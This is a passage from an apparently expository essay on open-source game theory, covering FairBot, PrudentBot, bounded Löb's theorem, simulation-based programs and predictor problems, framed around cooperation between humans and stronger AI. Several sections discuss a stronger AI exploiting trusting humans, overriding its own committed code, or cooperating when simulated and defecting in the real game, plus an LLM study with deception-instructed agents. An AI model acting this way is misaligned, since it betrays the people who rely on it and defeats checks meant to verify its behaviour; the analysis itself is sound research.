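An unconditional cooperator fails the second test. The table compares the two programs, with FairBot's or PrudentBot's payoff first in each pair:

| Opponent | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | both cooperate (2, 2) | both cooperate (2, 2) |
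| PrudentBot | both cooperate (2, 2) | both cooperate (2, 2) |
| Unconditional cooperator | both cooperate (2, 2) | PrudentBot defects, opponent cooperates (3, 0) |
| Unconditional defector | both defect (1, 1) | both defect (1, 1) |

PrudentBot needs the extra axiom in its second test to cooperate with FairBot or with a copy of itself. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because it can't prove that the defector will cooperate, but Peano arithmetic alone can't show that no such proof exists. With the extra axiom, PrudentBot can prove that FairBot passes the second test, and Peano arithmetic alone is enough to show that PrudentBot can prove this. The outcome then depends only on the first test. PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that FairBot will, and FairBot cooperates if it can prove that PrudentBot will, so Löb's theorem applies as it did to two FairBots. The same reasoning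 works for two PrudentBots.

The second test must also involve a third party. Barasz and colleagues prove that if an agent considers only how its opponent acts toward it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. The agent can't tell the two opponents apart, because both provably cooperate with it. To see that FairBot is willing to retaliate, the agent would have to look at how FairBot treats someone else.

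PrudentBot reasons correctly, cooperates with its peers and can't be exploited, but it defects against an unconditional cooperator, getting 3 and leaving the cooperator with 0. An agent's record of cooperating with its equals, even for good decision-theoretic reasons, is therefore no evidence that it will cooperate with agents that can't respond to what it does. General ability doesn't decide who gets exploited, since an agent of modest ability that can run FairBot gets 2 from PrudentBot, while a highly capable agent that always cooperates gets 0.

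This isn't a program equilibrium, because the author of the unconditional cooperator could get 2 instead of 0 by submitting FairBot. But FairBot only works for an agent that can read its opponent's code and act on what it finds. An agent that can do neither must defect to keep PrudentBot from exploiting it, and then it gets 1.

### Is it rational to exploit those who always cooperate?

Barasz and colleagues argue against counting FairBot's cooperation with unconditional cooperators as a merit. They describe a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could "defect" by mutating into something that puts its host in hospital, with a small chance of a wider outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, the person is in a prisoner's dilemma with an unconditional cooperator, yet nobody would conclude that they should infect their friends in return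 for the virus not mutating. Almost anything in nature that doesn't predict what an agent will do could count as an unconditional cooperator, and in the post announcing the work, LaVictoire warns against making concessions to rocks that happened not to fall.

The example is persuasive partly because nobody cares what happens to viruses. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that if people cared enough about a virus's welfare, they would prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting it, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. They also grant that one might negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. For a person dealing with a much stronger AI, the first exception depends on whether the AI cares about the person's welfare, and the second on whether the person can predict the AI's behaviour. PrudentBot's reasoning ensures neither, so a person who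 trusts the AI without being able to predict what it will do is open to exploitation, as the virus is.

Philosophers had already disagreed about whether to exploit unconditional cooperators. David Gauthier recommended that an agent cooperate with anyone who would cooperate if it did, including unconditional cooperators. Peter Danielson proposed an agent that exploits them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson wrote programs that approximate both policies. They did equally well against each other, copies of themselves and unconditional defectors, but Danielson's agent did better against unconditional cooperators. Like Danielson, Ken Binmore thought that rational players should be able to take advantage of an opponent's bad play, though he rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma altogether.

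But exploitation can lower an agent's payoff if other agents punish it. Duclaux and colleagues include a program called TitForTatBot, which cooperates with exactly those programs that cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. FairBot would get 2 against it, while PrudentBot would get 1, because TitForTatBot would defect and PrudentBot would predict this and defect too. Compared with FairBot, PrudentBot gains 1 each time it meets an unconditional cooperator and loses 1 each time it meets a TitForTatBot. If these four programs are the only ones and they meet at random, PrudentBot does better than FairBot only when unconditional cooperators outnumber TitForTatBots. Punishing exploitation also lowers TitForTatBot's own payoff, since it gets 1 against PrudentBot where FairBot gets 2.

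Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones became more common. Every starting population they sampled ended in full cooperation, and in most of them unconditional cooperators survived alongside FairBots and TitForTatBots. However, the eight programs did not include PrudentBot, which exploits unconditional cooperators. The programs that did exploit them did badly in other matches, but PrudentBot would not have that weakness in a population made up only of FairBots and unconditional cooperators. A few PrudentBots would score 2 against FairBots and each other, and 3 against unconditional cooperators, so they would spread while the unconditional cooperators died out.

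### No program is best against every opponent

PrudentBot isn't the best possible program, and no program could be best against every opponent, because for any program somebody could write another that defects against it and cooperates with all the rest. To exclude opponents that arbitrarily single out one program, Barasz and colleagues concentrate on what they call modal agents, whose choices depend only on what they can prove about how their opponent acts toward them and toward certain simpler agents. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but the copy-matching program isn't, because it reacts to its opponent's text and not just to its opponent's behaviour.

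If two modal agents ever behave differently toward some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. One example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with agents that it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator scores 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot scores 1. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally, but they could not turn that judgment into a precise standard by which PrudentBot is best.

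Modal agents can also miss chances to exploit others. JustBot cooperates with any agent that it can prove would cooperate with FairBot. A program that cooperated only with FairBot's exact code could therefore get 3 by defecting against JustBot while JustBot cooperated. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot behaves just like FairBot toward all of them.

For agents of unequal ability, the most important obstacle is a series of programs called WaitFairBots. Each cooperates only if a particular consistency claim is true and it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. The claims get stronger along the series. The first is that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the second is that it remains consistent when the first claim is added as an axiom, and later claims repeat this step many more times. All the claims are true, so they don't stop a WaitFairBot from cooperating. But its opponent needs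 axioms strong enough to establish the claim before it can prove that the WaitFairBot will cooperate, and every modal agent has only a fixed stock of such axioms. Barasz and colleagues report that any modal agent that defects against an unconditional defector will fail to cooperate with WaitFairBots far enough along the series.

A WaitFairBot of this kind has stronger axioms than PrudentBot and would reciprocate cooperation, yet both defect and get 1. More computing time wouldn't help PrudentBot, because the proof it needs doesn't exist in its system. An unconditional cooperator would get 2 from the same WaitFairBot. The caution that protects a weaker agent from exploitation can therefore also prevent mutual cooperation with a stronger agent that would reciprocate.

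In the online discussion of the work by Barasz and colleagues, one reader objected that an agent that refuses to cooperate without proof will in practice defect against anyone much smarter. The reply was that this depends on how the smarter agent uses its intelligence. It could look for simple proofs first, act at once on any it found, and save more elaborate reasoning for cases that simple proofs don't settle. A weaker agent could then prove how it would be treated without understanding the rest of the stronger agent's reasoning. On this account, the weaker agent defects only against agents that refuse to let it work out how they will respond.

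The stronger agent may have a selfish reason to make its cooperation verifiable. If the weaker agent runs FairBot, the stronger one gets a payoff of 2 if it cooperates in a way FairBot can verify, and at most 1 otherwise. Critch and colleagues note that FairBot therefore rewards legible cooperation. The incentive disappears if the weaker agent would cooperate anyway.

### What the proofs take for granted

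LaVictoire and colleagues conclude that their results do not yet imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The proofs rest on four idealisations.

Each agent must have full and reliable access to the other's code. LaVictoire and colleagues admit this would be unusual even among artificial agents, and treat it as a limiting case of the partial information agents normally have about each other. The code each agent reads must also be the code that runs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players could secretly change what their programs do, the equilibria in which neither player randomises would produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

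The agents can also search for proofs without limit, as if they could consult an oracle that tells them whether any given statement is provable. No real program could do this for every statement. LaVictoire and colleagues argue that versions with a limited but large enough proof budget would behave the same way. Critch and colleagues have proved this for two FairBots but were unsure whether existing logic covers every modal agent, and Oesterheld notes that PrudentBot raises further unsolved problems. An outside observer can often work out what limited programs will do without running their enormous searches. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) describes computer-checked proofs of how nine such programs play against one another, and an AI system that found proofs for 40 of the 45 pairings by itself.

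A third assumption is that the agents share a formal language. They can use different programming languages, but each must be able to translate the other's program into statements of arithmetic, and they need enough common axioms for Löb's theorem to apply to both. People have no source code that could be translated this way. Barasz and colleagues think people's ability to read one another only very slightly resembles what their agents do. They consider governments and companies a closer match, though not a straightforward one.

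Critch and colleagues suggest how the idea might work for institutions. Suppose two organisations each have a firm policy of cooperating once they know the other will. They inspect each other's rules, culture and staff, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The prediction is circular, but once both sides have read it and seen that the inspection records support it, their policies lead them to cooperate, which makes it true. The statement isn't a contract and carries no penalty. It works only if the policies actually govern what the organisations do.

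That condition corresponds to the last idealisation, that the players have agreed to let programs act for them. In Tennenholtz's game, a programmer submits a program and has no further say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a player who merely forms an intention that others can see. Others have little reason to expect the player to carry out that intention if there is something to gain by ignoring it. A program binds its owner only as long as the owner can't replace it or override its decision. A stronger agent may well be able to do both after the weaker one has read the code, and in that case even a correct proof about the program doesn't establish what the stronger agent will do.

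## What happens when reasoning power is limited and unequal

A real program must eventually stop looking for a proof and act. DupocBot is FairBot with a limit on its proof search. The name, from Critch and colleagues, stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Given a proof budget of k characters, DupocBot checks whether any text up to that length is a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate. CupodBot, introduced earlier as CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection.

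The budget matters even against the simplest opponents. With a budget of 10 characters, CupodBot cannot write out a proof that an unconditional defector will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough for CupodBot to find the proof, defect and get 1. A DupocBot limited to 10 characters makes the opposite mistake. It defects against an unconditional cooperator and gets 3, but only because it cannot prove that its opponent will cooperate.

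### Löb's theorem with a budget

FairBot's cooperation with a copy of itself rests on Löb's theorem, which puts no limit on the length of proofs. Andrew Critch proves a version with a limit in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two DupocBots with budget k cooperate with each other", and let f(k) be a length that grows faster than the logarithm of k. The theorem, for proof systems in which checking a proof is cheap, is:

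If the axioms prove that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is some number K such that they also prove p(k) for every k greater than K.

The logarithm comes from the number of digits needed to write k. A single general proof of fixed length covers every large k, and adding a line that substitutes a particular k turns it into a proof about that k. If k is a trillion, that line has to contain a 13-digit number. The proof's length therefore grows with the number of digits in k, while the budget grows with k itself and eventually exceeds the length of the proof.

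Critch's proof follows the original one but keeps track of lengths:

1. Choose a length g(k) that grows faster than log k but more slowly than f(k). Construct a sentence Ψ(k) equivalent to "if Ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
2. Suppose that Ψ(k) has such a proof. The axioms can confirm this at a modest extra cost, and the two results together give a proof of p(k) that is still shorter than f(k).
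3. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is then true. This is what Ψ(k) states, so the axioms prove Ψ(k) for every large k.
4. That general proof has a fixed length, so its version for a particular k needs only about log k characters more. It fits within g(k), and p(k) follows.

The theorem's assumption is easy to check for two DupocBots with budget k. If some proof of at most k characters shows that they cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. So, by the theorem, they cooperate when k is large enough. The theorem doesn't give the budget needed, and Duclaux and colleagues also prove only that a threshold exists. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that an ordinary home computer could play the match if the programs searched for proofs more cleverly.

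Neither agent needs to be certain that the other will cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least q. When q is at least one half and the budgets are large, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 80% when q is 0.9.

### Two agents with different budgets

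A second theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* covers agents with different designs and different budgets, m and n. It has three requirements:

- Each agent must be fair, which means that finding a proof of the other's cooperation is enough to make it cooperate. The axioms must be able to prove this about it.
- Both budgets must exceed a threshold r, which depends on the two designs.
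- Each agent must search further when its opponent's code is longer. An agent with budget m must consider proofs of up to m + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code and G is a function that grows fast enough.

If all three hold, the agents cooperate however far apart m and n are.

The third requirement exists because a proof about a program must specify that program, including its budget. Writing the budget usually takes little space, since a budget of a trillion trillion has only 12 more digits than a budget of a trillion. But if the stronger agent's budget had more digits than the weaker agent could write, the weaker agent couldn't state what it was trying to prove. The allowance G removes this obstacle. If the work of checking a proof is proportional to its length, as Critch expects of real theorem provers, G needs to grow only slightly faster than the length of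 the opponent's code. A weaker agent with a fixed memory may still lack room for this allowance when its opponent's code is very long.

Now suppose that both agents run DupocBot, the stronger with a budget of a trillion characters and the weaker with a budget of 10.

1. The weaker agent can't write the statement "the stronger agent will cooperate" in 10 characters, let alone prove it. It defects.
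2. The statement that the weaker agent will cooperate is therefore false. The axioms prove only true statements, so the stronger agent finds no proof of it, and a larger budget would not help.
3. The stronger agent defects too. Each gets 1, when each would have got 2 if both budgets had been above the threshold.

The same thing happens whenever the weaker agent's budget is too small for it to find its proof, and the stronger agent's trillion-character budget does not help.

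The stronger agent might do better with a simpler program. If it submitted one that always cooperates, the weaker agent would need only a short proof of this, and both would get 2 if the weaker agent's budget allowed that proof. But if the stronger agent overestimated that budget, the weaker agent would find no proof and defect, and the stronger agent would get 0. So a stronger agent that wants to be easy to read has to know roughly how much the weaker one can prove.

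### Proving that a search has failed

Duclaux and colleagues checked how twelve such programs play using Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The result described earlier, that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when their budgets are equal, holds at every budget, even one too small to prove anything. But it depends on every proof having a mirror image of the same length, so it doesn't extend to unequal budgets, where the mirror image may be too long for one of the programs.

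Two facts that Duclaux and colleagues use are enough to determine what happens when the budgets are extremely unequal. First, if a search fails, there is always a proof of this from the axioms that checks every candidate, but it may be exponentially longer than the search. Second, any proof that a search fails has a minimum length. As with unlimited proofs, it also shows that the axioms are consistent, here in the limited sense that no proof of up to about n characters derives a contradiction from them, where n is the length of the search. Proving this takes at least n^ε characters for some fixed ε above zero.

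Suppose that DupocBot's budget is exponentially larger than CupodBot's. CupodBot defects only if it can prove that DupocBot's search fails, and any such proof is too long for CupodBot to find, so it cooperates. DupocBot can go through CupodBot's entire search and prove that it fails. This proves that CupodBot will cooperate, so DupocBot cooperates too. If CupodBot has the exponentially larger budget instead, DupocBot can't prove that CupodBot's search fails, so it defects. CupodBot proves this and defects too.

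| Budgets | DupocBot | CupodBot | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot's exponentially larger | cooperates | cooperates | 2, 2 |
| Equal | defects | cooperates | 3, 0 |
| CupodBot's exponentially larger | defects | defects | 1, 1 |

CupodBot thus gets a payoff of 0 against a DupocBot of equal power and 2 against a far stronger one, so a wider gap can help the weaker agent. This happens only because DupocBot's rule is to cooperate once it proves that its opponent will cooperate. A selfish agent with the same budget could use the same proof to conclude that defecting is safe.

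The bottom row supports a more general conclusion. A weaker agent can verify a much stronger DupocBot using only a few extra digits, because DupocBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. But it can't verify a much stronger CupodBot, which cooperates only when a very long search finds no proof that its opponent will defect. A stronger agent that wants weaker ones to trust it should therefore not make its cooperation depend on failing to find a reason to defect.

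Failed proof searches cause problems even between equally capable programs. Of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs, 9 have outcomes that depend on whether a program can prove, within its own budget, that another search of about the same size fails, and nobody knows whether it can. One of the twelve cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. It cooperates with DupocBot only after failing to prove that its opponent is CupodBot, and DupocBot may be unable to prove that this search will fail. PrudentBot has the same problem, because it must prove that its opponent would defect against a defector. Duclaux and colleagues show that a version with a limited budget exists, but whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the same open question.

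### Running the other agent

Proofs are little use against a program that nobody can interpret, such as a large neural network. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*) study programs that run their opponents instead. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and does whatever the opponent does. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested copies eventually cooperates without running its opponent. The copy that ran it then cooperates too, and so on up to the real players.

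Since the chain stops at each level with probability ε, each player starts a chain of (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 9 if ε is 0.1 and 99 if it is 0.01. A smaller ε takes more computing time but gives more protection against exploitation. Against an unconditional defector, the program cooperates with probability ε, so it averages 1 − ε and is not strictly unexploitable. The defector averages 1 + 2ε, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating as long as ε is below one half.

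The two agents can have different probabilities of cooperating outright. If the weaker one does so a tenth of the time and the stronger one almost never does, a chain that the weaker agent starts still averages about 18 simulations. But half of these simulate the stronger agent, and simulating it even once may take more computing power than the weaker agent has.

An agent that can't finish simulating the other needs a default move. If the weaker agent defaults to defection, the stronger agent runs it, sees the defection and nearly always defects as well. If it defaults to cooperation, it cooperates whatever program the stronger agent submits, so a selfish stronger agent can defect and get 3 while the weaker agent gets 0. The weaker agent must therefore also be able to run the stronger one, because otherwise the stronger agent loses nothing by submitting a program that defects. The weaker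 agent's reason to cooperate depends in the same way on the stronger agent's ability to run it.

People who have a copy of an AI model and the computers to run it could see what it does even if they can't follow its reasoning. The AI couldn't simulate a person in the same way, because it has no program for a person to run. The simulation also has to be representative of how the model acts. Cooper and colleagues design their programs so that a simulated copy can't tell that it is simulated, but a very capable agent might be able to tell, cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

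With three players, each program has to simulate two others. Every simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one if ε is below one half, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Their programs can then support any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold it down to. Like Tennenholtz's theorem, this result allows very lopsided deals. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't support all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can.

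### Agents that read imperfectly

Language models can write programs for these games and read each other's. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well twelve models read. They took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. In one version of the test, they replaced every name in the code with a random string so that the models couldn't rely on revealing names. On that version, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 84.2% of the time. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B was right 65.6% of the time when it reasoned step by step and 43.6% when it didn't. Current models are far more capable, but the spread in accuracy helps show how a poor reader affects its opponent's incentives.

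Suppose these error rates carried over to a one-shot game, applied equally to cooperators and defectors, and the reader cooperated whenever it predicted cooperation. Against o4-mini, a player would average 1.68 by cooperating and 1.32 by defecting. Against the smaller model, it would average 1.31 by cooperating and 1.69 by defecting. Cooperating gives the higher average only when the reader is more than 75% accurate, the same threshold as for near copies. A selfish player would therefore defect against the smaller model, however well it could read that model's code in turn.

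Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had one model, Kimi K2, write the programs for both sides. In each of ten runs, the two agents wrote new programs ten times, after seeing the opponent's previous program. Each pair of programs played ten moves. Some agents had instructions simply to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other agent, and some to deceive where it helped. The honest agents lost only a moderate amount to the others. In simulated evolution on the prisoner's dilemma, honest and deceptive populations were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximizers took over the population.

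These results provide little evidence about one-shot games between unequal agents, because the same model played both sides and the programs could respond to earlier moves. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and relied much more on past play after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

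Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information programs had about their opponents. Each of eight programs received only probabilities for which program it was facing. It cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it would normally cooperate with exceeded a set threshold. With information measured from 0 (none) to 1 (the exact program), full cooperation first became an equilibrium at 0.14 when the threshold was 0.5, and at 0.48 when it was 0.8. Programs that required certainty needed full information. These figures are for signals based on how the programs behave. Both players always had equally good information, so the experiment shows the effect of limited but not unequal information.

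### Agents that learn

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace programs with agents that each adjust a single number, θ. The probability that agent 1 cooperates is σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ measures how strongly each agent's behaviour responds to the other's number. Each agent repeatedly changes its own number by a small amount in whichever direction raises its own payoff. If both start near even odds of cooperating, they move toward cooperation when γ is greater than

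γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (T + R − P − S).

With the standard payoffs, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and the other agent's cooperation raises it by 2. If the other's probability of cooperating rises by γ for each unit that the agent's own rises, the agent gains from cooperating when 2γ is greater than 1, so the threshold for γ is 1/2.

Learning to cooperate doesn't guarantee that cooperation will last. Todorov and colleagues examined a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a coupling of 0.7, well above that game's threshold of 3/7. Each agent has a number it can change. When both numbers are as high as the model allows, both agents almost certainly cooperate, yet either could gain about 1 by changing its number by a large amount. An agent that learns in small steps may never discover this, but a more capable agent that considered all its options would, and it would stop cooperating.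 With a coupling of 1.5, neither agent would gain from such a change.

In this model both agents have the same coupling, and Todorov and colleagues leave unequal couplings to future work. But the calculation for the first steps is easy to extend, because what each agent learns at first depends on how strongly the other responds to it. Suppose the stronger agent responds closely to the weaker one, with a coupling above one half, while the weaker agent can't respond to the stronger one at all. The weaker agent then starts by learning to cooperate, and the stronger one starts by learning to defect.

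### Which gaps are harmless and which are fatal

A difference in speed is the easiest to overcome. Trying every text of up to k characters takes time that grows exponentially with k, but checking a finished proof is quick. Critch and colleagues point out that two DupocBots would finish in a fraction of a second if the right proof were the first one they tried. A stronger agent could find the proof and send it to the weaker one. The weaker agent wouldn't have to trust the sender, because an invalid proof would fail the check. A difference in budgets is also harmless if both agents are fair, both budgets are above the threshold, and the weaker agent can search further when the stronger one's code is long.

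A gap in reasoning power prevents mutual cooperation when the weaker agent can't tell what the stronger one will do, whether because the proof is too long, the simulation takes too much computation, or its reading of the stronger agent is too unreliable. Reading the weaker agent better doesn't solve this, because the stronger agent's selfish reason to cooperate is that the weaker one would otherwise defect. If the weaker agent defects whenever it can't tell, both lose the benefits of cooperation. If it cooperates anyway, a selfish stronger agent that sees this will exploit it.

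## When predicting better leaves an agent worse off

An agent that can predict its opponent's move may end up with less than the opponent. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a game between a human and an agent that can simulate the human completely. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

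The human knows little about the agent except that it is a very good predictor. They reason that if they write 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, the most it can then get. Both do so, and the agent gets $8 less than the human despite being the better predictor. Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Vladimir Slepnev. In the discussion of *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem* (2018), Wei Dai could not find the game in the work they cite and thought it was probably Dai's own.

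The agent runs a version of UDT that searches for proofs. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that some policy would achieve each one, and adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof. In the number game, it can trace the human's reasoning and prove that the human writes 9. It then finds no proof that any number would earn it more than 1, but it can prove that writing 1 would earn it 1. Both its prediction and its proof are correct.

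Any two numbers that add up to 10 form a Nash equilibrium, so the rules don't favor 9 and 1 over 5 and 5. The split depends on which player treats the other's number as fixed. Because the agent predicts the human's number, it is in the position of the player who moves second. A reader of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) pointed out that the result would be the same if the human showed their number and left the room before the agent chose.

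The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. The same discussion includes a smaller game with numbers from 0 to 3. A human who writes 2 gets 2 if the agent foresees it and writes 1, but gets nothing if the agent wrongly expects a 1 and writes 2. A human who writes 1 gets 1 in either case. If the agent is right with probability p, writing 2 yields 2p on average, so it beats writing 1 whenever the agent is right more than half the time. In the full game, a human who could otherwise count on an even split should write 9 if the agent's accuracy is above 5/9, or about 56%.

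Readers also noted that the game resembles Chicken more than the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve, so the best reply to an aggressive move is to give way. The discussion of Abram Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) includes a match between a human and a far more powerful agent that swerves unless it can prove that the human will. One participant said that they would drive straight, since the agent would simulate this and swerve. To be certain that the agent will swerve, the human has to assume that it won't falsely prove that they swerve. This means assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which the agent can't prove from its own axioms. Another participant concluded that a human who makes this assumption can predict the agent better than the agent can predict itself.

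### Newcomb's problem with a weaker predictor

In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem that grew out of similar prisoner's dilemmas Dai and others had discussed. Slepnev (2011), in *Example decision theory problem*, posted the problem with a way to formalize it. The boxes hold the usual amounts, but the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can run the predictor's whole program, while the predictor has to rely on general reasoning about the agent. *When to take one box, when to take two* notes that a predictor could easily copy the state of an AI that runs on a digital computer. In Drescher's problem, such a copy would be little help because the predictor doesn't have time to run it.

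Drescher's argument goes as follows:

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and finds out whether the opaque box is full.
2. It now treats the contents of the box as settled and, like a CDT agent, takes both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty.
3. The predictor can work this out without running the agent, because the agent takes both boxes whatever it finds.
4. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

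An agent too slow to run the predictor might have taken one box and got $1,000,000.

One early reader objected that the problem contradicts itself, because the predictor treats the prediction as depending on the agent's choice and the agent does not. But the outcome is consistent, since the agent takes both boxes, as the predictor foresaw. The reader had noticed an error in the agent's reasoning, which ignores the fact that the prediction depends on the agent's own decision procedure.

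The proof-searching version of UDT never finds a proof that taking one box leads to a full box. It can't show that the predictor is able to follow its reasoning, because it doesn't know in advance that it will use only a small part of its computing power. So being updateless doesn't lead it to take one box after finding out what is in it, even though an agent with that policy would have found the box full.

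### Stronger axioms and longer searches

Two formal cases help separate the effects of strong axioms from those of computing time. In each, one player reasons in Peano arithmetic and the other in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough for almost all of mathematics. ZFC proves that everything Peano arithmetic proves about whole numbers is true, but Peano arithmetic can't prove the same about ZFC.

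The agent looks for a proof that one of its two acts leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It performs the first act for which it finds a proof. The predictor fills the opaque box if it proves that the agent will take one box, and otherwise leaves the opaque box empty.

Suppose first that the agent searches all ZFC proofs up to some large length N, and the predictor searches Peano proofs of any length.

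1. The agent's search is finite, so a Peano proof can trace all of it. If the agent takes one box, Peano arithmetic therefore proves that it does.
2. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is right about this. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes one box, it does.
3. The agent can therefore prove that it takes one box if and only if the predictor can prove that it will. The length of this proof grows only with the logarithm of N, so it fits within the agent's limit when N is large.
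4. It follows that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. The agent finds no proof that it can get $1,001,000. If it did, it would take both boxes, the predictor would prove this and leave the opaque box empty, and ZFC would have proved something false.
5. The agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

With the two methods swapped, the agent searches Peano proofs of any length and the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N.

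1. The predictor's search is now finite, so the agent can trace it and prove whether the opaque box is full.
2. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, so it takes both.
3. If the box is empty, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,000. It finds no proof of anything better, so it takes both.
4. The predictor can't trace the agent's search, but it can prove steps 1 to 3 in ZFC within its limit. It leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

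| Agent | Predictor | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, proofs up to length N | Peano arithmetic, any length | one box | $1,000,000 |
| Peano arithmetic, any length | ZFC, proofs up to length N | both boxes | $1,000 |

Only the ZFC agent can prove that the prediction will be right, but unlike the Peano agent, it can't find out what the prediction is. Since the swap changes both axioms and computing time, the two cases alone don't show which change leaves an agent worse off.

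However, stronger axioms would not help an agent that can trace the predictor's whole search. If such an agent found the box full, it would prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and take both. But the predictor fills the box only after proving that the agent will take just one, and it proves only true statements, so the box must be empty. The ZFC agent gets the million partly because it can't trace the whole search.

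One can defend the Peano agent's choice by arguing that it has no proof that the predictor's axioms are even consistent, and so no reason to trust the prediction. But the agent also proves that taking one box would bring it nothing, which is worrying because an agent that did take one box could have got $1,000,000.

The same thing can happen in a prisoner's dilemma. A selfish agent that first computes its opponent's move will defect whatever that move is. A weaker opponent can foresee this without simulating anything, so both defect.

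### Choosing a policy before simulating

A person facing the weak predictor could resolve to take one box before thinking about what the predictor will do, but the proof-searching version of UDT has no way to stop searching and decide. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposes policy selection as a remedy, in which the agent chooses a rule for acting before it has worked out everything it could about the case.

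UDT already chooses a rule for responding to observations. Demski extends the idea to the results of the agent's own calculations. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved and improves them the longer it runs. An agent with enough time to run the inductor for n steps does the following:

1. It runs the inductor for a much shorter time f(n), for example log n. If n is a million, that is about 20 steps (using logarithms to base 2).
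2. It uses these rough early beliefs to estimate the expected payoff of each policy, and picks the best. A policy is a program that takes the agent's later beliefs as input and gives an act as output.
3. It runs the inductor for the full n steps and acts as the policy directs.

The agent can still simulate its opponent and use what it learns, but only in the way its policy allows.

In Demski's version of agent simulates predictor, the predictor runs for g(n) steps, fewer than the agent's n. Axioms no longer need separate treatment, because a logical inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust stronger proof systems. If f(n), the time the agent spends choosing its policy, is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can work out which policy the agent will choose. The agent therefore chooses to take one box regardless, because that policy leads to a full box, while simulating the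 predictor and then taking both boxes leads to an empty one.

The best policy depends on how the predictor decides what to put in the box. If it fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take one box, the agent does best by taking one box slightly more than 95% of the time, which earns almost $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, the agent should always take one box.

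Policy selection also helps the agent in the number game, but at the human's expense. Suppose the human learns of the agent's policy with probability r and gives the best reply to it, and otherwise writes 9. Giving the best reply to whatever the human writes earns the agent 1. Always writing 5 earns it 5r on average, which is better if r is above one fifth. Always writing 9 earns it 9r, so it prefers 9 to 5 whenever r is positive. In Newcomb's problem, an early choice earns the agent a million dollars and costs the predictor nothing, whereas committing early to 9 in the number game takes $8 from a human who learns of it and leaves both players with nothing if the human doesn't. The risk that both get nothing grows if both sides are racing to commit.

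### How early is early enough

Demski calls policy selection "a dirty trick" because its success depends on a careful choice of f. An agent that chooses its policy too late already knows what the predictor did, while one that chooses too early may have beliefs too poor to judge any policy. A slower-growing f handles more problems, but the agent then takes longer to reach sensible policies. Demski offers no principled way to choose f.

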